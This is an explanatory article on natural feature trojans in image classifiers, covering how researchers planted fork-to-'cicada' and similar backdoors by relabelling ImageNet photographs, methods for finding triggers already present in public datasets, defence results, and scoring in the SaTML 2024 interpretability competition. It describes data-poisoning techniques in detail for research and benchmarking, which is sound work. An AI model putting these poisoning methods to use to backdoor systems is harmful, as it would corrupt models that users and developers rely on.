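# Natural feature trojans in neural networks and how competitions measure success at finding them

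## What is a natural feature trojan?

A natural feature trojan is a fault that someone plants in an image classifier so that it gives a chosen wrong answer when a photograph contains a particular ordinary object. The standard example is a network that labels most photographs correctly but tends to return "cicada" when the picture contains a fork. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted that fault and eleven others in one network. They wanted to know whether existing interpretability methods, which are methods for explaining in human terms what a neural network has learned, would help people find the faults. A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, later invited outside teams to do better.

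### Classifiers, triggers and poisoned data

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds the network labelled photographs, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. Most of the networks in this subject are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up their answers from small local patterns in the picture. The photographs usually come from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes and a separate set of 50,000 validation images for checking trained networks. Each picture has one label, for its main object. A natural feature trojan uses one of the unlabelled things in the frame, such as the fork beside a plate.

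A trojan is a fault planted in a neural network that makes it produce a chosen wrong output when the input contains a particular feature. The feature is called the trigger, and the wrong label is called the target class. Security researchers more often use the word "backdoor". The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the two words as synonyms. When the trigger is absent, a trojaned network performs about as well as a clean one, so a good score on ordinary test images is weak evidence that a network has no trojan.

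The usual way to plant one is data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning broadly as an attack on the training stage of a machine-learning system, and backdoor poisoning as the variety that makes a model misclassify inputs containing a trigger. The poisoner slips examples into the training set in which the trigger and the target class go together. In the formulation of Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022), training then minimises

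Σ ℓ(y, F(x)) over the clean examples + Σ ℓ(t, F(x′)) over the poisoned examples,

where F is the network, ℓ the loss, x a clean picture with correct label y, x′ a picture with the trigger in it, and t the target class. Nothing in the procedure marks the second sum as illegitimate, and the network learns to satisfy both. Outsiders can get at the data because, as Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, people who train large networks often rely on third-party datasets or on pictures from the internet.

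### Patch, style and natural feature trojans

The benchmark of Casper and colleagues has three types of trojan. A patch trojan responds to a small image pasted into the picture. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in the frame tends to make the network answer "bullfrog". A style trojan responds to style transfer, a technique that keeps the content of a photograph but redraws it in the texture and colours of another image. When a photograph is redrawn in the style that the benchmark names "Jaguar", the network answers "vizsla", a breed of hunting dog. A natural feature trojan responds to something that was in the scene when the photograph was taken, such as a fork.

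A trigger can also be more or less choosy about the rest of the picture. The smiley, the jaguar style and the fork are universal triggers, meaning that they work on images of any class. A class-universal trigger works only on images of one source class. In the same network a green star turns a wallet into an "orangutan", while the training data taught the network to ignore that star on anything else. Casper and colleagues made half of their patch and style trojans class-universal because some real failures come from a single confusing feature and others from an unusual combination of features. All their natural feature trojans are universal. (Security papers have their own words for the same distinction: Dao and colleagues write "all-to-one" and "one-to-one".)

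### Only the label changes

The poisoner plants a patch trojan by editing pictures and then changing their labels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government programme on trojan detection, describes this method for the programme's image classifiers, with a coloured polygon on a traffic sign as the trigger. Style trojans also require editing, but of the whole picture.

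A poisoner creates a natural feature trojan by relabeling training images that already contain the trigger feature, without changing any pixels. Casper and colleagues used a ready-made detector to find training photographs that contained a fork, and relabeled some of them "cicada". Their technique resembles that of Wenger and colleagues, who give the example of photographs of tables with a pencil on them. If the poisoner changes the labels of these photographs from "table" to "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger.

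This matters most once the network is in use. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines X as the set of ordinary inputs and X* as the set of inputs that set off the trojan. If the trigger is a pasted pattern, someone has to create the inputs in X*, and the two sets do not overlap. If ordinary inputs can already contain the trigger, X* lies inside X. For the fork trojan, X* is the set of photographs with forks in them, and any user who uploads a picture of dinner may set it off. The same analysis limits the choice of trigger. The correct answer and the planted answer conflict on X*, so X* has to be a small part of X or the network's ordinary accuracy will suffer, which rules out a feature as common as daylight.

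Researchers disagree about whether an attacker would want such a trigger. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, count it as a strength. In their example, a car's sign-recognition system reads a certain advertisement as a stop sign, and the attacker doesn't have to alter any billboards because the advertisements are already up. Dao and colleagues take the opposite view of physical triggers that work for everyone. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, the system will misidentify innocent people who wear them, and somebody will complain. The two groups are considering different attackers. Accidental activations help an attacker who wants the network to fail widely but hurt one who wants exclusive access.

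Relabelling also leaves a trace in the labels. If a photograph of a plate of food is labelled "cicada", Dao and colleagues think a human inspector would easily catch the error. Wenger and colleagues argue that modern datasets are too large to inspect by hand. Someone who receives the trained network without its training data cannot inspect the labels at all.

### "Semantic", "physical" and "natural" backdoors

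The security literature has several names for neighbouring ideas, and they do not line up neatly with "natural feature trojan".

The term closest to "natural feature trojan" is "semantic backdoor". Bagdasaryan and colleagues define it as a backdoor that works on unmodified digital inputs, for instance one that makes a classifier label all purple cars as birds. Their definition is wider than that of a natural feature trojan because the trigger can be an attribute, such as a colour, or something that never occurs without the attacker, such as a special hat that only the attacker owns. Two years later, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov restricted "semantic" to triggers that can occur without any action by the attacker when the network is in use. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to backdoors in which the attacker adds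 to one class a set of natural images from outside the network's normal task. These images need not share any object that could be called the trigger.

The term "physical backdoor" refers to how the trigger gets into the picture. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) trained face-recognition networks to react to seven everyday items, including a bandana and sunglasses, which an attacker would put on before facing the camera. To do so, they photographed ten volunteers and collected 3,205 images. The fork is also a physical trigger by this definition, since it is a real object in a real scene, but it appears there without an attacker bringing it. These categories can be applied loosely. Abbasi and colleagues' survey defines semantic triggers as natural attributes and accessories, yet discusses datasets of naturally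 co-occurring objects under patch triggers.

"Natural" causes the most confusion, because authors attach it to different things:

- **The trigger's presence in the scene.** This is the sense in "natural feature trojan". *FreeEagle* (2023), a paper on trojan detection, uses "natural trigger" in much the same way, with a sheep in a green meadow as the trigger.
- **The trigger's appearance.** *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) calls its triggers natural although an image-editing model adds them to existing pictures, for example by giving a person black sunglasses. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, likewise write of natural-looking triggers, by which they mean items such as one particular pair of sunglasses.
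- **The dataset.** A "natural backdoor dataset", in the vocabulary of Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, is a set of existing photographs in which a possible trigger object already appears next to objects of several other classes. Someone still has to do the relabelling.
- **The origin of the fault.** Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, say "natural backdoor" for a weakness in a network that nobody tampered with.

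The last usage is the most likely to mislead. Tao and colleagues describe a trigger-like weakness that a network picked up from ordinary training data, whereas a natural feature trojan is one that somebody plants on purpose. "Natural vulnerability" is a clearer name for the weakness they describe.

### Why researchers plant triggers that people can recognise

Casper and colleagues deliberately chose noticeable triggers because they wanted to test tools that help people understand networks, and such a test requires triggers that a person can see and name. Security research has focused most on imperceptible triggers, which an attacker would normally prefer.

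Researchers who plant a trojan in a network know which trigger a method should find. Suppose that a method examines an ordinary network and produces an image suggesting that the network associates buckets with apples. The association may be a real quirk of the network or an artefact of the method, and the researchers have no known answer to check it against. If they had planted an apple-to-bucket trojan, they would have one. According to the competition's report, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), the advantage of trojans over naturally occurring bugs is that the organisers can tell whether an interpretation is causally correct.

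They also argue that hunting for trojans resembles hunting for unknown bugs, since the trigger is a novel feature that an available test set would not reveal. This argument fits a smiley patch, which no ordinary photograph contains, better than it fits a fork. The poisoned photographs came from ImageNet, which already has pictures of forks, so someone could find the trigger by sorting the data by background object and looking at the network's errors. The difficulty with a natural trigger is knowing which of many everyday objects to check.

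*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, the call for entries, describes finding trojans as a "basic sanity check" and acknowledges that many real bugs may not resemble trojans. Casper and colleagues add that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, which is a reason to expect real debugging to be harder. They also leave open how strongly failure on the benchmark should count against a tool.

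### Three quantities called "success rate"

Reports of this research use the language of success for three quantities that measure different things.

The attack success rate is the share of images containing the trigger that the network assigns to the target class. Abbasi and colleagues write it as the probability that F(T(x)) = t, where F is the network, T applies the trigger to a test image x, and t is the target class. A natural trigger doesn't have to be applied this way, because the rate can be measured on photographs that already contain the object. For a class-universal trojan, only images of the source class count. The "success rate" column in Casper and colleagues' list of trojans gives this rate, which is 30.8% for the fork trojan. It measures how well the trojan was planted and doesn't indicate whether anyone can find it.

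The identification rate is the share of survey participants who pick the true trigger from eight options after seeing a method's output. It is a score for the method, and blind guessing would score 12.5%. This rate is also often called a "success rate" in print. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's web page, uses the term this way, and the "49% success rate" that entrants were challenged to beat is the identification rate averaged over twelve trojans. A trojan can have a high attack success rate and a low identification rate. One of the style trojans, triggered by elephant skin, has an attack success rate of 100%, yet none of the nine methods in the original benchmark succeeded in helping people identify style trojans.

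The secret-trigger count is the number of undisclosed natural triggers, out of four, that a contestant named correctly. It doesn't involve a survey. Because the rules allowed any means of finding the answer, the count reflects both the method and the people who ran it and interpreted its output. MIT CSAIL congratulates "five successful entries" on this task, which each named between one and four triggers correctly.

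## How is a natural feature trojan planted, and how often does it work?

The smiley patch has an attack success rate of 95.8%, about three times that of the fork trojan in the same network. Every patch and style trojan works on most of the images that contain its trigger, while every natural feature trojan works on fewer than half. The poisoning procedure explains part of the difference.

### Poisoning the benchmark network

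Casper and colleagues planted the trojans by fine-tuning a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained network on new or altered data. They fine-tuned the ResNet-50 for two epochs, or two passes through the ImageNet training set.

The triggers look different from one another by design, and each target class was drawn at random, so sandwiches lead to "cellphone" and donuts to "spoonbill". The random draw makes the results easier to interpret. A clean network would rarely label an image of a fork "cicada", so almost every such label comes from the trojan.

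To find photographs containing the natural triggers, Casper and colleagues used a pretrained object detector, a network that finds and names the objects in a picture and gives each one a confidence score. They adjusted the minimum score for each trigger until about 1 photograph in 1,500 passed, then relabelled those photographs.

Each natural trojan used one in 1,500 of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs, or about 870. An average class has about 1,300 photographs of its own, so during fine-tuning around 40% of the pictures labelled "cicada" were ones in which the detector had found a fork.

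The patch trojans needed half as many poisoned images, 1 in 3,000. Casper and colleagues pasted a patch of 64 by 64 pixels at a random place in a picture of 224 by 224, covering about 8% of the picture. They varied the patch's colours and added noise so that it was not identical every time. They also blurred its edges, because otherwise the network might have learned to react to any sharp-edged square. For the style trojans, they redrew 1 picture in 3,000 in the chosen style.

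For the class-universal trojans, the researchers paired every poisoned image with a counterexample, a picture of something else that had the same trigger but kept its correct label.

After fine-tuning, the network's accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 clean validation images was 2.9 percentage points lower, which means about 1,450 more errors. The natural trojans may have caused some of these errors, since ordinary validation photographs contain forks and chairs. In another version of the paper, Casper and colleagues report a loss of under 2 points and say that all but one of the natural trojans worked on at least 40% of images. The second figure doesn't match the published list of rates, where only one of the four natural trojans then disclosed, the donut trojan, exceeds 40%. The list is the better source because it gives a number for each trojan and the competition's organisers later reprinted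 it.

### Attack success rates of the 16 trojans

The network contained 16 trojans. Twelve were public from the start, and Casper and colleagues disclosed the triggers of the other four after the competition.

| Trigger | Type | Source class | Target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
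| Green star | Patch | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
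| Donut | Natural feature | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |
| Spoon (secret) | Natural feature | Any | Lawn mower | 24.2% |
| Carrot (secret) | Natural feature | Any | Drum | 32.2% |
| Chair (secret) | Natural feature | Any | Coho salmon | 17.6% |
| Potted plant (secret) | Natural feature | Any | Punching bag | 40.0% |

The eight natural feature trojans work 33% of the time on average, compared with 94% for the eight patch and style trojans. Among the natural feature trojans, the secret ones average 28.5% and the public ones 37.4%.

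Even the weakest of these trojans has a large effect, causing the network to label one in six photographs of chairs as a coho salmon. But a user who tested the network on three or four photographs of chairs could easily see nothing wrong.

The differences among the natural trojans are less certain than the gap between trojan types. If the detector passes the same share of validation photographs as of training photographs, each natural trigger has only about 33 test pictures. A rate of one third measured on 33 pictures has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. On that rough estimate, chance could easily explain the difference between fork and apple, but not the one between fork and smiley.

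### Why the natural trojans work less often

In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Stephen Casper, who led the benchmark, gave two reasons why natural feature trojans worked less often than the other types. The detector was far from perfect, and natural objects vary in type, shape, orientation and position. A shortage of poisoned data doesn't explain the difference, because the natural feature trojans had twice as many poisoned images as the other types.

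The second reason is that natural objects vary more in appearance. The smiley is one small picture with some noise added, while a fork may be silver or plastic, seen from the side or from above, half under a napkin or in somebody's hand. The network has to learn what all these forks have in common from about 870 examples. The order of the rates loosely fits this explanation. Donuts and potted plants, which tend to be compact and distinctive, have the highest rates, and forks, spoons and chairs, which are thin or often partly hidden, have the lowest. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just eight triggers and the sampling errors are large.

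Detector errors can lower the trojan's success rate in three ways. If the detector reports a fork where there is none, a photograph without the trigger gets the label "cicada" and becomes a misleading training example. If it misses a fork, the photograph keeps its correct label, and the network trains on a fork that does not mean "cicada". If the researchers also used the detector to choose the test photographs, its false alarms count as failures of the trojan. For example, if a fifth of the photographs it picked had no fork, a trojan that responded perfectly to forks would score only about 80%.

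Wenger and colleagues used another network to list the objects in each ImageNet photograph, and checked its lists for 20 photographs by hand. At the confidence threshold they chose, the network had listed 14 objects that were not there and missed 16 that were. They count an average of 2.9 objects per ImageNet photograph, so the network probably listed about 58 objects in the 20 photographs, of which roughly a quarter were wrong. Casper and colleagues used a different procedure and kept only the 1 in 1,500 photographs with the strongest detections, which probably meant fewer false alarms and more missed objects.

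The fixed quota may have weakened the chair trojan in particular. Chairs surely appear in more than 1 in 1,500 indoor photographs. Once the quota was full, the remaining chair photographs kept their correct labels, so the network trained on many chairs without the trojan's target label. This is an inference from the procedure, but it would explain why the most ordinary object in the list has the lowest success rate.

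The class-universal patches also came with counterexamples, yet they still work on 92% and 98% of images. The network could distinguish those counterexamples because a star changes the label to "orangutan" only when it is on a wallet. No difference that clear separates a relabelled chair from one that the detector scored slightly lower.

The main subject of the photograph can also keep the trigger from working. A picture with a fork in it may be mostly pizza, and the network learned before fine-tuning to label such pictures "pizza". This can't be the whole explanation, because a smiley pasted onto a picture of a dog nearly always works as a trigger, even though the dog is the main subject. Unlike the smiley, forks were already familiar to the network. Casper and colleagues note that any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food, so fine-tuning had to override an existing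 association in two epochs.

Nobody has separated these causes. Researchers could do so by checking every detection by hand, or by relabelling every photograph that contains a fork, rather than a fixed number of them, and then measuring the rates again. The distinction matters for interpreting the competition's results, because a weakly planted trojan may also be harder to find.

### Which detector, and which objects?

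Casper and colleagues describe the detector only as a pretrained feature detector. Casper told AXRP in May 2023 that the poisoning code had been left out of the public repository because of the upcoming competition. Patches and style images are easy to remove from code before publishing it, but contestants would have learned from the detector's name which kinds of object could be secret triggers. Casper offered to send the code privately to anyone who gave up the right to compete.

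The detector was probably trained on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public collection of photographs that researchers often use to train object detectors, although Casper and colleagues do not confirm this. The triggers fork, spoon, apple, sandwich, carrot, donut, chair and potted plant are all among COCO's 80 object categories. COCO also uses the term "potted plant", where another list might have "houseplant". A contestant who guessed this could have narrowed the search from all everyday objects to those 80 categories.

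Casper and colleagues write that they made sure the natural triggers were disjoint from ImageNet's classes. The names don't overlap, but some of the objects do. ImageNet has no class called "spoon", but it has "wooden spoon", and it has "ladle", which is the source class of the wood grain trojan. It has no "potted plant", but it has "flowerpot", which Wenger and colleagues list among their possible ImageNet triggers. It also has several kinds of chair, including rocking chairs and folding chairs, and one kind of apple, the Granny Smith. The organisers treated some of these as equivalent when they marked the contestants' answers, recording "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct guesses.

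Some of the triggers overlap with classes the network had already learned to recognise. A photograph of a wooden spoon, for example, has a correct label that is nearly the name of the trigger, and this label competes with the trojan's target label, "lawn mower". The overlap may reduce success rates a little, since the spoon, chair, apple and potted plant trojans average 30% and the other four average 36%. But the potted plant trojan has the second-highest rate of the eight, which is evidence against a large effect.

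Second, the overlap makes some triggers easier to find with a test set. ImageNet's labels already group the validation photographs of wooden spoons and flowerpots, so anyone could check whether a network often gives the same unexpected answer for one of these groups.

### Finding triggers that already occur in public datasets

Casper and colleagues picked their triggers first and then looked for photographs of them. Wenger and colleagues instead searched public datasets for objects that already appear often enough, and beside enough different things, to serve as triggers. They did this because the staged photographs for the earlier face-recognition experiments had taken months to make.

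One method for finding triggers treats a dataset as a graph. Each kind of object is a point, and a line between two points records how many photographs contain both objects. The method drops any line with a count below 15. A good trigger is a point with strong connections to many others. The method finds such points using four standard measures of centrality, one of which counts how many of the shortest paths through the graph pass through a given point.

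The next step is to choose which classes to poison. These should all appear with the trigger but seldom with each other. If scarves and guitars often appeared in the same photograph, the network would have trouble learning which of the two the label referred to. In a graph where points are classes and lines join classes that appear together, the method therefore looks for a large independent set, meaning a group of points with no lines between them. Finding the largest such set is computationally very hard, so the method uses an approximation.

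The search produced many candidates in both ImageNet and Open Images, another large public collection. Wenger and colleagues kept those with at least five classes, 200 clean photographs per class and 50 with the trigger. They rejected triggers such as "human hand" because people would constantly set them off by accident. The remaining triggers included jeans, doormats and chain-link fences in ImageNet, and jeans, wheels and chairs in Open Images.

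To test the triggers, the researchers trained small classifiers, most with ten classes and at least 250 clean photographs per class. They poisoned a fifth of the training data. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, gave it a new output layer and trained only the last layers for 50 epochs. Their "trigger accuracy" is the attack success rate. The table gives averages over the three most central triggers in each dataset.

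| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Images | No poisoning | 79% | 0% |
| Open Images | Poisoned, independent classes | 72% | 68% |
| Open Images | Poisoned, classes may overlap | 58% | 63% |
| ImageNet | No poisoning | 81% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Poisoned, independent classes | 70% | 58% |
| ImageNet | Poisoned, classes may overlap | 59% | 71% |

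Choosing independent classes clearly protects ordinary accuracy. Wenger and colleagues say it also strengthens attacks, but only the Open Images results support that. On ImageNet the attack worked more often without it, although each rate is uncertain by 8 to 10 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

These attacks work about twice as often as the natural trojans in the benchmark of Casper and colleagues, but they poison about 300 times as large a share of the data and reduce accuracy more. The benchmark also has 100 times as many classes, which seems to matter. With jeans as the ImageNet trigger, the attack success rate was 71% in a ten-class network, 64% when Wenger and colleagues added five unpoisoned classes, and 58% when they added ten. They suspect that better training settings would recover some of the loss. Extending the trend to 1,000 classes would be guesswork, but its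 direction is consistent with the benchmark's low success rates.

Chairs were one of the three triggers that averaged 68% on Open Images, yet they produced the weakest trojan in the benchmark. So a chair can apparently be a good trigger when the poisoner has many relabelled examples and few classes.

Variation in the trigger also matters in these experiments. Wenger and colleagues compare their results with those from an earlier dataset of staged photographs of household objects, where the trigger was always a brightly coloured sticker. With the same proportion of poisoned data, 20%, that attack worked 84% of the time. Like a fork, the sticker is a real object in a real scene, but it looks much the same in every picture, as a patch does. The staged dataset was also smaller and simpler, so the uniform trigger may not explain the whole difference.

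The attacks were hard to remove. Wenger and colleagues tested five existing defences on networks trained with the six triggers. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small pattern that would push any image into a given class, identified the correct target class in 16% of the networks. Activation Clustering and STRIP, which look for poisoned examples, detected 10% and 4% of them. Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers in the network's internal representations, detected 65%, but deleting the flagged examples and retraining the network reduced the attack success rate by only 4% on average. SentiNet, which uses maps of the image regions that most influence the network's answer, flagged the trigger in 57% of poisoned images.

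### Attacks that leave the labels correct

All of these trojans depend on wrong labels, which an inspector could in principle notice. Dao and colleagues (2024) studied physical triggers that can be planted with correct labels, in face recognition and animal classification. Unlike the fork trojan, which changes labels but not pixels, their method takes correctly labeled photographs of the target class and adds faint changes to the pixels, so that the network processes them as if the trigger were present. After training, the real trigger object sets off the backdoor.

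An earlier attack on lane detection for self-driving cars, triggered by a set of traffic cones, also kept its annotations correct. Wenger and colleagues cite it as confirmation that poisoning with digitally altered images can produce a backdoor that real objects activate on the road. Neither attack's results can be compared directly with the benchmark's 33% average, because the tasks and poisoning methods are different. Dao and colleagues also found that objects other than the intended trigger sometimes activated their backdoors. Attack success rates don't include these cases because they cover only images that contain the trigger.

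## How did the SaTML 2024 competition turn finding a trojan into a success rate?

The competition had two challenges. In the main one, entrants submitted images or captions for the 12 public trojans and were scored on the identification rate. In the second, they were scored on how many secret triggers they identified. Entrants knew that the network had trojans and which wrong labels the trojans caused, so they didn't have to tell a trojaned network from a clean one, as some other trojan-detection competitions require.

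### What entrants submitted

The main challenge ran from September 2023 to March 2024. The rules that MIT CSAIL published required ten machine-generated images for each of the 12 trojans, or ten items in another medium such as text. Entrants also had to send a short description of their method and the code to reproduce its output. The organisers would reject an entry if it was incomplete, if they could not reproduce it, or if it relied entirely on somebody else's existing code. They would show every other entry to 100 paid survey participants. The entrant with the best score would win $4,000 and become a co-author of the competition's report.

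The score is the mean identification rate over the 12 trojans,

S = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₂) / 12,

where p₁ is the identification rate for the first trojan, and so on.

Entrants had to beat a success rate of 49%, which Casper and colleagues had reached by showing participants the images from nine methods together, 90 for each trojan. They had also tested each method separately, and the best scored 47%. They note that the combination's lead was not statistically significant. Entrants could show only ten images per trojan.

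Natural feature trojans make up only a third of the score. A method that led every participant to the right answer on all four natural triggers but left them guessing on the other eight trojans would score (4 × 100% + 8 × 12.5%) / 12, or about 42%, which is below the mark to beat. A method that worked perfectly on the patch and style trojans but left participants guessing on the natural ones would score 71%, well above it. Judging how well a method finds natural triggers therefore requires the separate rates for each trojan.

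The main challenge was also not blind, because the 12 triggers were public. An entrant could adjust a method until its images for the fork trigger looked like forks. The organisers could run the code to confirm that it produced the images, but they could not confirm that the entrant would have chosen the same program without knowing the trigger. In the original benchmark, Casper and colleagues had each method produce 100 images per trojan and kept the ten with the best loss, which did not require knowing the trigger. The competition's published rules set no such procedure for entrants.

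### Who answered, and what they saw

For the original benchmark, Casper and colleagues ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one for all nine together. They sent each survey to 100 people, and nobody could take more than one, because someone who had seen a clear fork in one method's images might then have recognised a vague fork in another's. Because of this rule, any comparison between two methods also compares two groups of people.

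Each survey had 13 questions, one for each of the 12 trojans and an attention check. The attention check showed images with an obvious answer, and Casper and colleagues discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. Some of the published rates may therefore be based on slightly fewer than 100 answers. The check removes most careless participants, but if it had eight options like the other questions, someone who clicked at random would still pass one time in eight.

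The participants were English-speaking adults who do paid tasks online. On AXRP, Casper compared them to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. He acknowledged that people in countries where forks are less common might be slower to recognize one in a blurry image, but he was not very worried because all the triggers are ordinary things.

The participants did not need to know anything about neural networks. They were told that algorithms had synthesised the images and were then asked, "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" They were not told how the method worked or what its typical flaws were. The identification rate therefore measures whether people unfamiliar with a method think its output resembles the trigger, which is only the last step of finding a trojan.

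Casper thinks people who knew the methods would do better. His example is a set of images that one method generated for the fork trojan. They showed something like a pile of spaghetti against a grey background with stripes like the tines of a fork. Participants tended to answer "bowl", and only 1% chose "fork". Casper said he would probably have answered "fork" because he knows that stripes tend to set off feature detectors inside networks, though he already knew the right answer. He described the survey results as a "probable floor", at least on average, but there is little evidence on how much better an expert would do. When Casper informally showed colleagues some images for patch trojans, they typically got about two out of four right.

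The survey was also easier than real debugging in one respect, because it listed eight candidates that included the answer, and a person who suspects a fault in a network has no such list.

### The choice of wrong options

The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends on its wrong answers. Casper and colleagues aimed for moderate difficulty by using objects that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning as the wrong answers. These are the options for the four public natural triggers.

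| Trigger | Wrong options |
|---|---|
| Fork | Car, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet, stapler |
| Apple | Bush, bottle, lettuce, goat, berries, clouds, shoes |
| Sandwich | Salad, pizza, omelette, spaghetti, stir fry, nachos, waffle |
| Donut | Muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, Danish, pie, croissant |

Participants need to make out more detail in an image to answer some of the four questions than others. On the donut question, an image that looks vaguely like something baked still leaves eight plausible answers. An image that looks vaguely like cutlery is enough to answer the fork question, because the list contains no knife or spoon. A participant who sees a round fruit can rule out nearly everything except "apple" and "berries". A method could therefore score higher on forks than on donuts merely because the fork question is easier.

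### Words for natural triggers, pictures for the rest

The answer options also depended on the type of trojan, with pictures for the eight patch and style trojans and words for the four natural feature trojans. With pictures, a participant could compare the method's images directly with the smiley emoji or the sample of elephant skin.

The formats differ because a patch trojan has one exact trigger image, whereas a photograph of one particular fork might not resemble the fork that a method has produced. But the formats also test different skills. People can match pictures by colour and texture without knowing what they are looking at, while choosing between words requires them to recognise an object, though any version of the object will do.

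It isn't obvious whether word options or picture options are easier. Researchers could find out by showing the same fork images to two groups, one choosing among words and the other among photographs, but Casper and colleagues report no such test. Every natural trigger had word options and every other trigger had picture options, so their data cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the trojan type. A 60% identification rate on a natural trigger is therefore not clearly equivalent to a 60% rate on a patch. Comparing two methods on the same trojan is safer, because both groups of participants chose from the same list.

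### How a useless image can score well

Casper and colleagues warn that a multiple-choice survey can make a failed method look successful. Participants had to choose one of the eight options even when an image looked like nothing recognizable. They would then pick the closest match, which could happen to be correct.

They suspect that this happened with TABOR, an existing method that tries to reconstruct a trigger by optimisation. Its images for the benchmark looked essentially like random noise, yet 28% of participants picked the right answer for the jaguar style, 32% for elephant skin and 45% for jellybeans. A speckled image probably looks more like a heap of jellybeans than most other things.

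The same effect can also lower scores. Of the 108 identification rates (nine methods on 12 trojans), 26 are 5% or lower. If participants had guessed at random, only about one of the 108 would be that low. In most of these cases a wrong option must have looked better than the right one, as the bowl did with the spaghetti image. That image contained a real clue to the fork but scored 1%, while TABOR's noise scored 45% on jellybeans. A single rate, high or low, is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the images.

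The organisers could have shown a control group of 100 people images that contain no information about the triggers, such as images the same methods had made from a version of the network without trojans. The share who still picked "fork" would be the proper baseline for the fork question. The original benchmark had no control group, so 12.5%, the rate for blind guessing, has to serve as the baseline for every question.

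### Correcting for guessing

Test designers have an old formula for removing lucky guesses from a score. Suppose that a share k of the participants recognise the trigger and that everyone else guesses at random among the eight options. The share who answer correctly is then

p = k + (1 − k)/8,

and solving for k gives

k = (p − 1/8) / (7/8).

For p = 49%, this is 0.365 / 0.875, or about 42%. On these assumptions, the score to beat corresponds to recognition in that share of cases, and lucky guesses account for the other seven percentage points. A score of 12.5% becomes zero, and 100% stays at 100%.

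Formula scoring, a rule for marking exams, gives the same result. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* defines it as a rule under which a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1) points, where n is the number of options. With eight options, the penalty is 1/7 and the average score, p − (1 − p)/7, is the same 42%. The score increases linearly with p, so the methods stay in the same order, and correcting the average is the same as averaging the corrected rates.

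The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (1988) calls the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer, since the corrected scores do not approximate what people would have scored without guessing. The main criticism in the testing literature, according to the review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, is that many people have partial knowledge and make informed guesses.

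Partial knowledge can substantially affect the results of this survey. If an image allows participants to rule out four of the eight options and tells them nothing else, a quarter of them will guess correctly. The formula converts this 25% to 14%, the same result as if one participant in seven had recognised the trigger, even though none of them did.

Systematic errors cause bigger problems. The formula turns TABOR's 45% on jellybeans into a recognition rate of 37% for images that were essentially noise. It turns the 1% for the spaghetti image into −13%, which is impossible for a share of people. The corrected figure of 42% is still a useful reminder that random guessing scores 12.5% rather than zero. But it isn't an estimate of how many people understood the images, particularly since the average of 49% combines trojans that nearly everyone identified with others that hardly anyone did.

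### Letting a model take the survey

Surveys are expensive and slow, so Casper and colleagues also tried automatic scoring with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP converts a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it gives similar embeddings to a picture and a description that fits it.

To answer a survey question, a program computes the embedding of the method's image and those of the eight options. It then measures the similarity sᵢ between the image and each option i, and converts the eight similarities into confidences that add up to 1:

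confidence in option i = exp(c·sᵢ) / Σ exp(c·sⱼ),

where the sum runs over all eight options and c is a fixed constant. For patch and style trojans, the program compares the method's image with pictures, and for natural triggers with words, just as the human participants did.

The method's score is CLIP's confidence in the correct option, averaged over the ten images. For two methods that visualise neurons inside the network, Casper and colleagues used only the image on which CLIP's confidence was highest, because each of the ten images shows a different neuron and most may be unrelated to the trojan.

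People identified the trojans more often than CLIP did. The best single method averaged 47% with people as the markers, while no method averaged more than 21% with CLIP. The difference was clearest for the fork trojan. For one method, 98% of participants recognised the fork, but CLIP's confidence in "fork" did not exceed 5% for any of the nine methods. Casper and colleagues concluded that human trials were the best standard until automatic marking improved.

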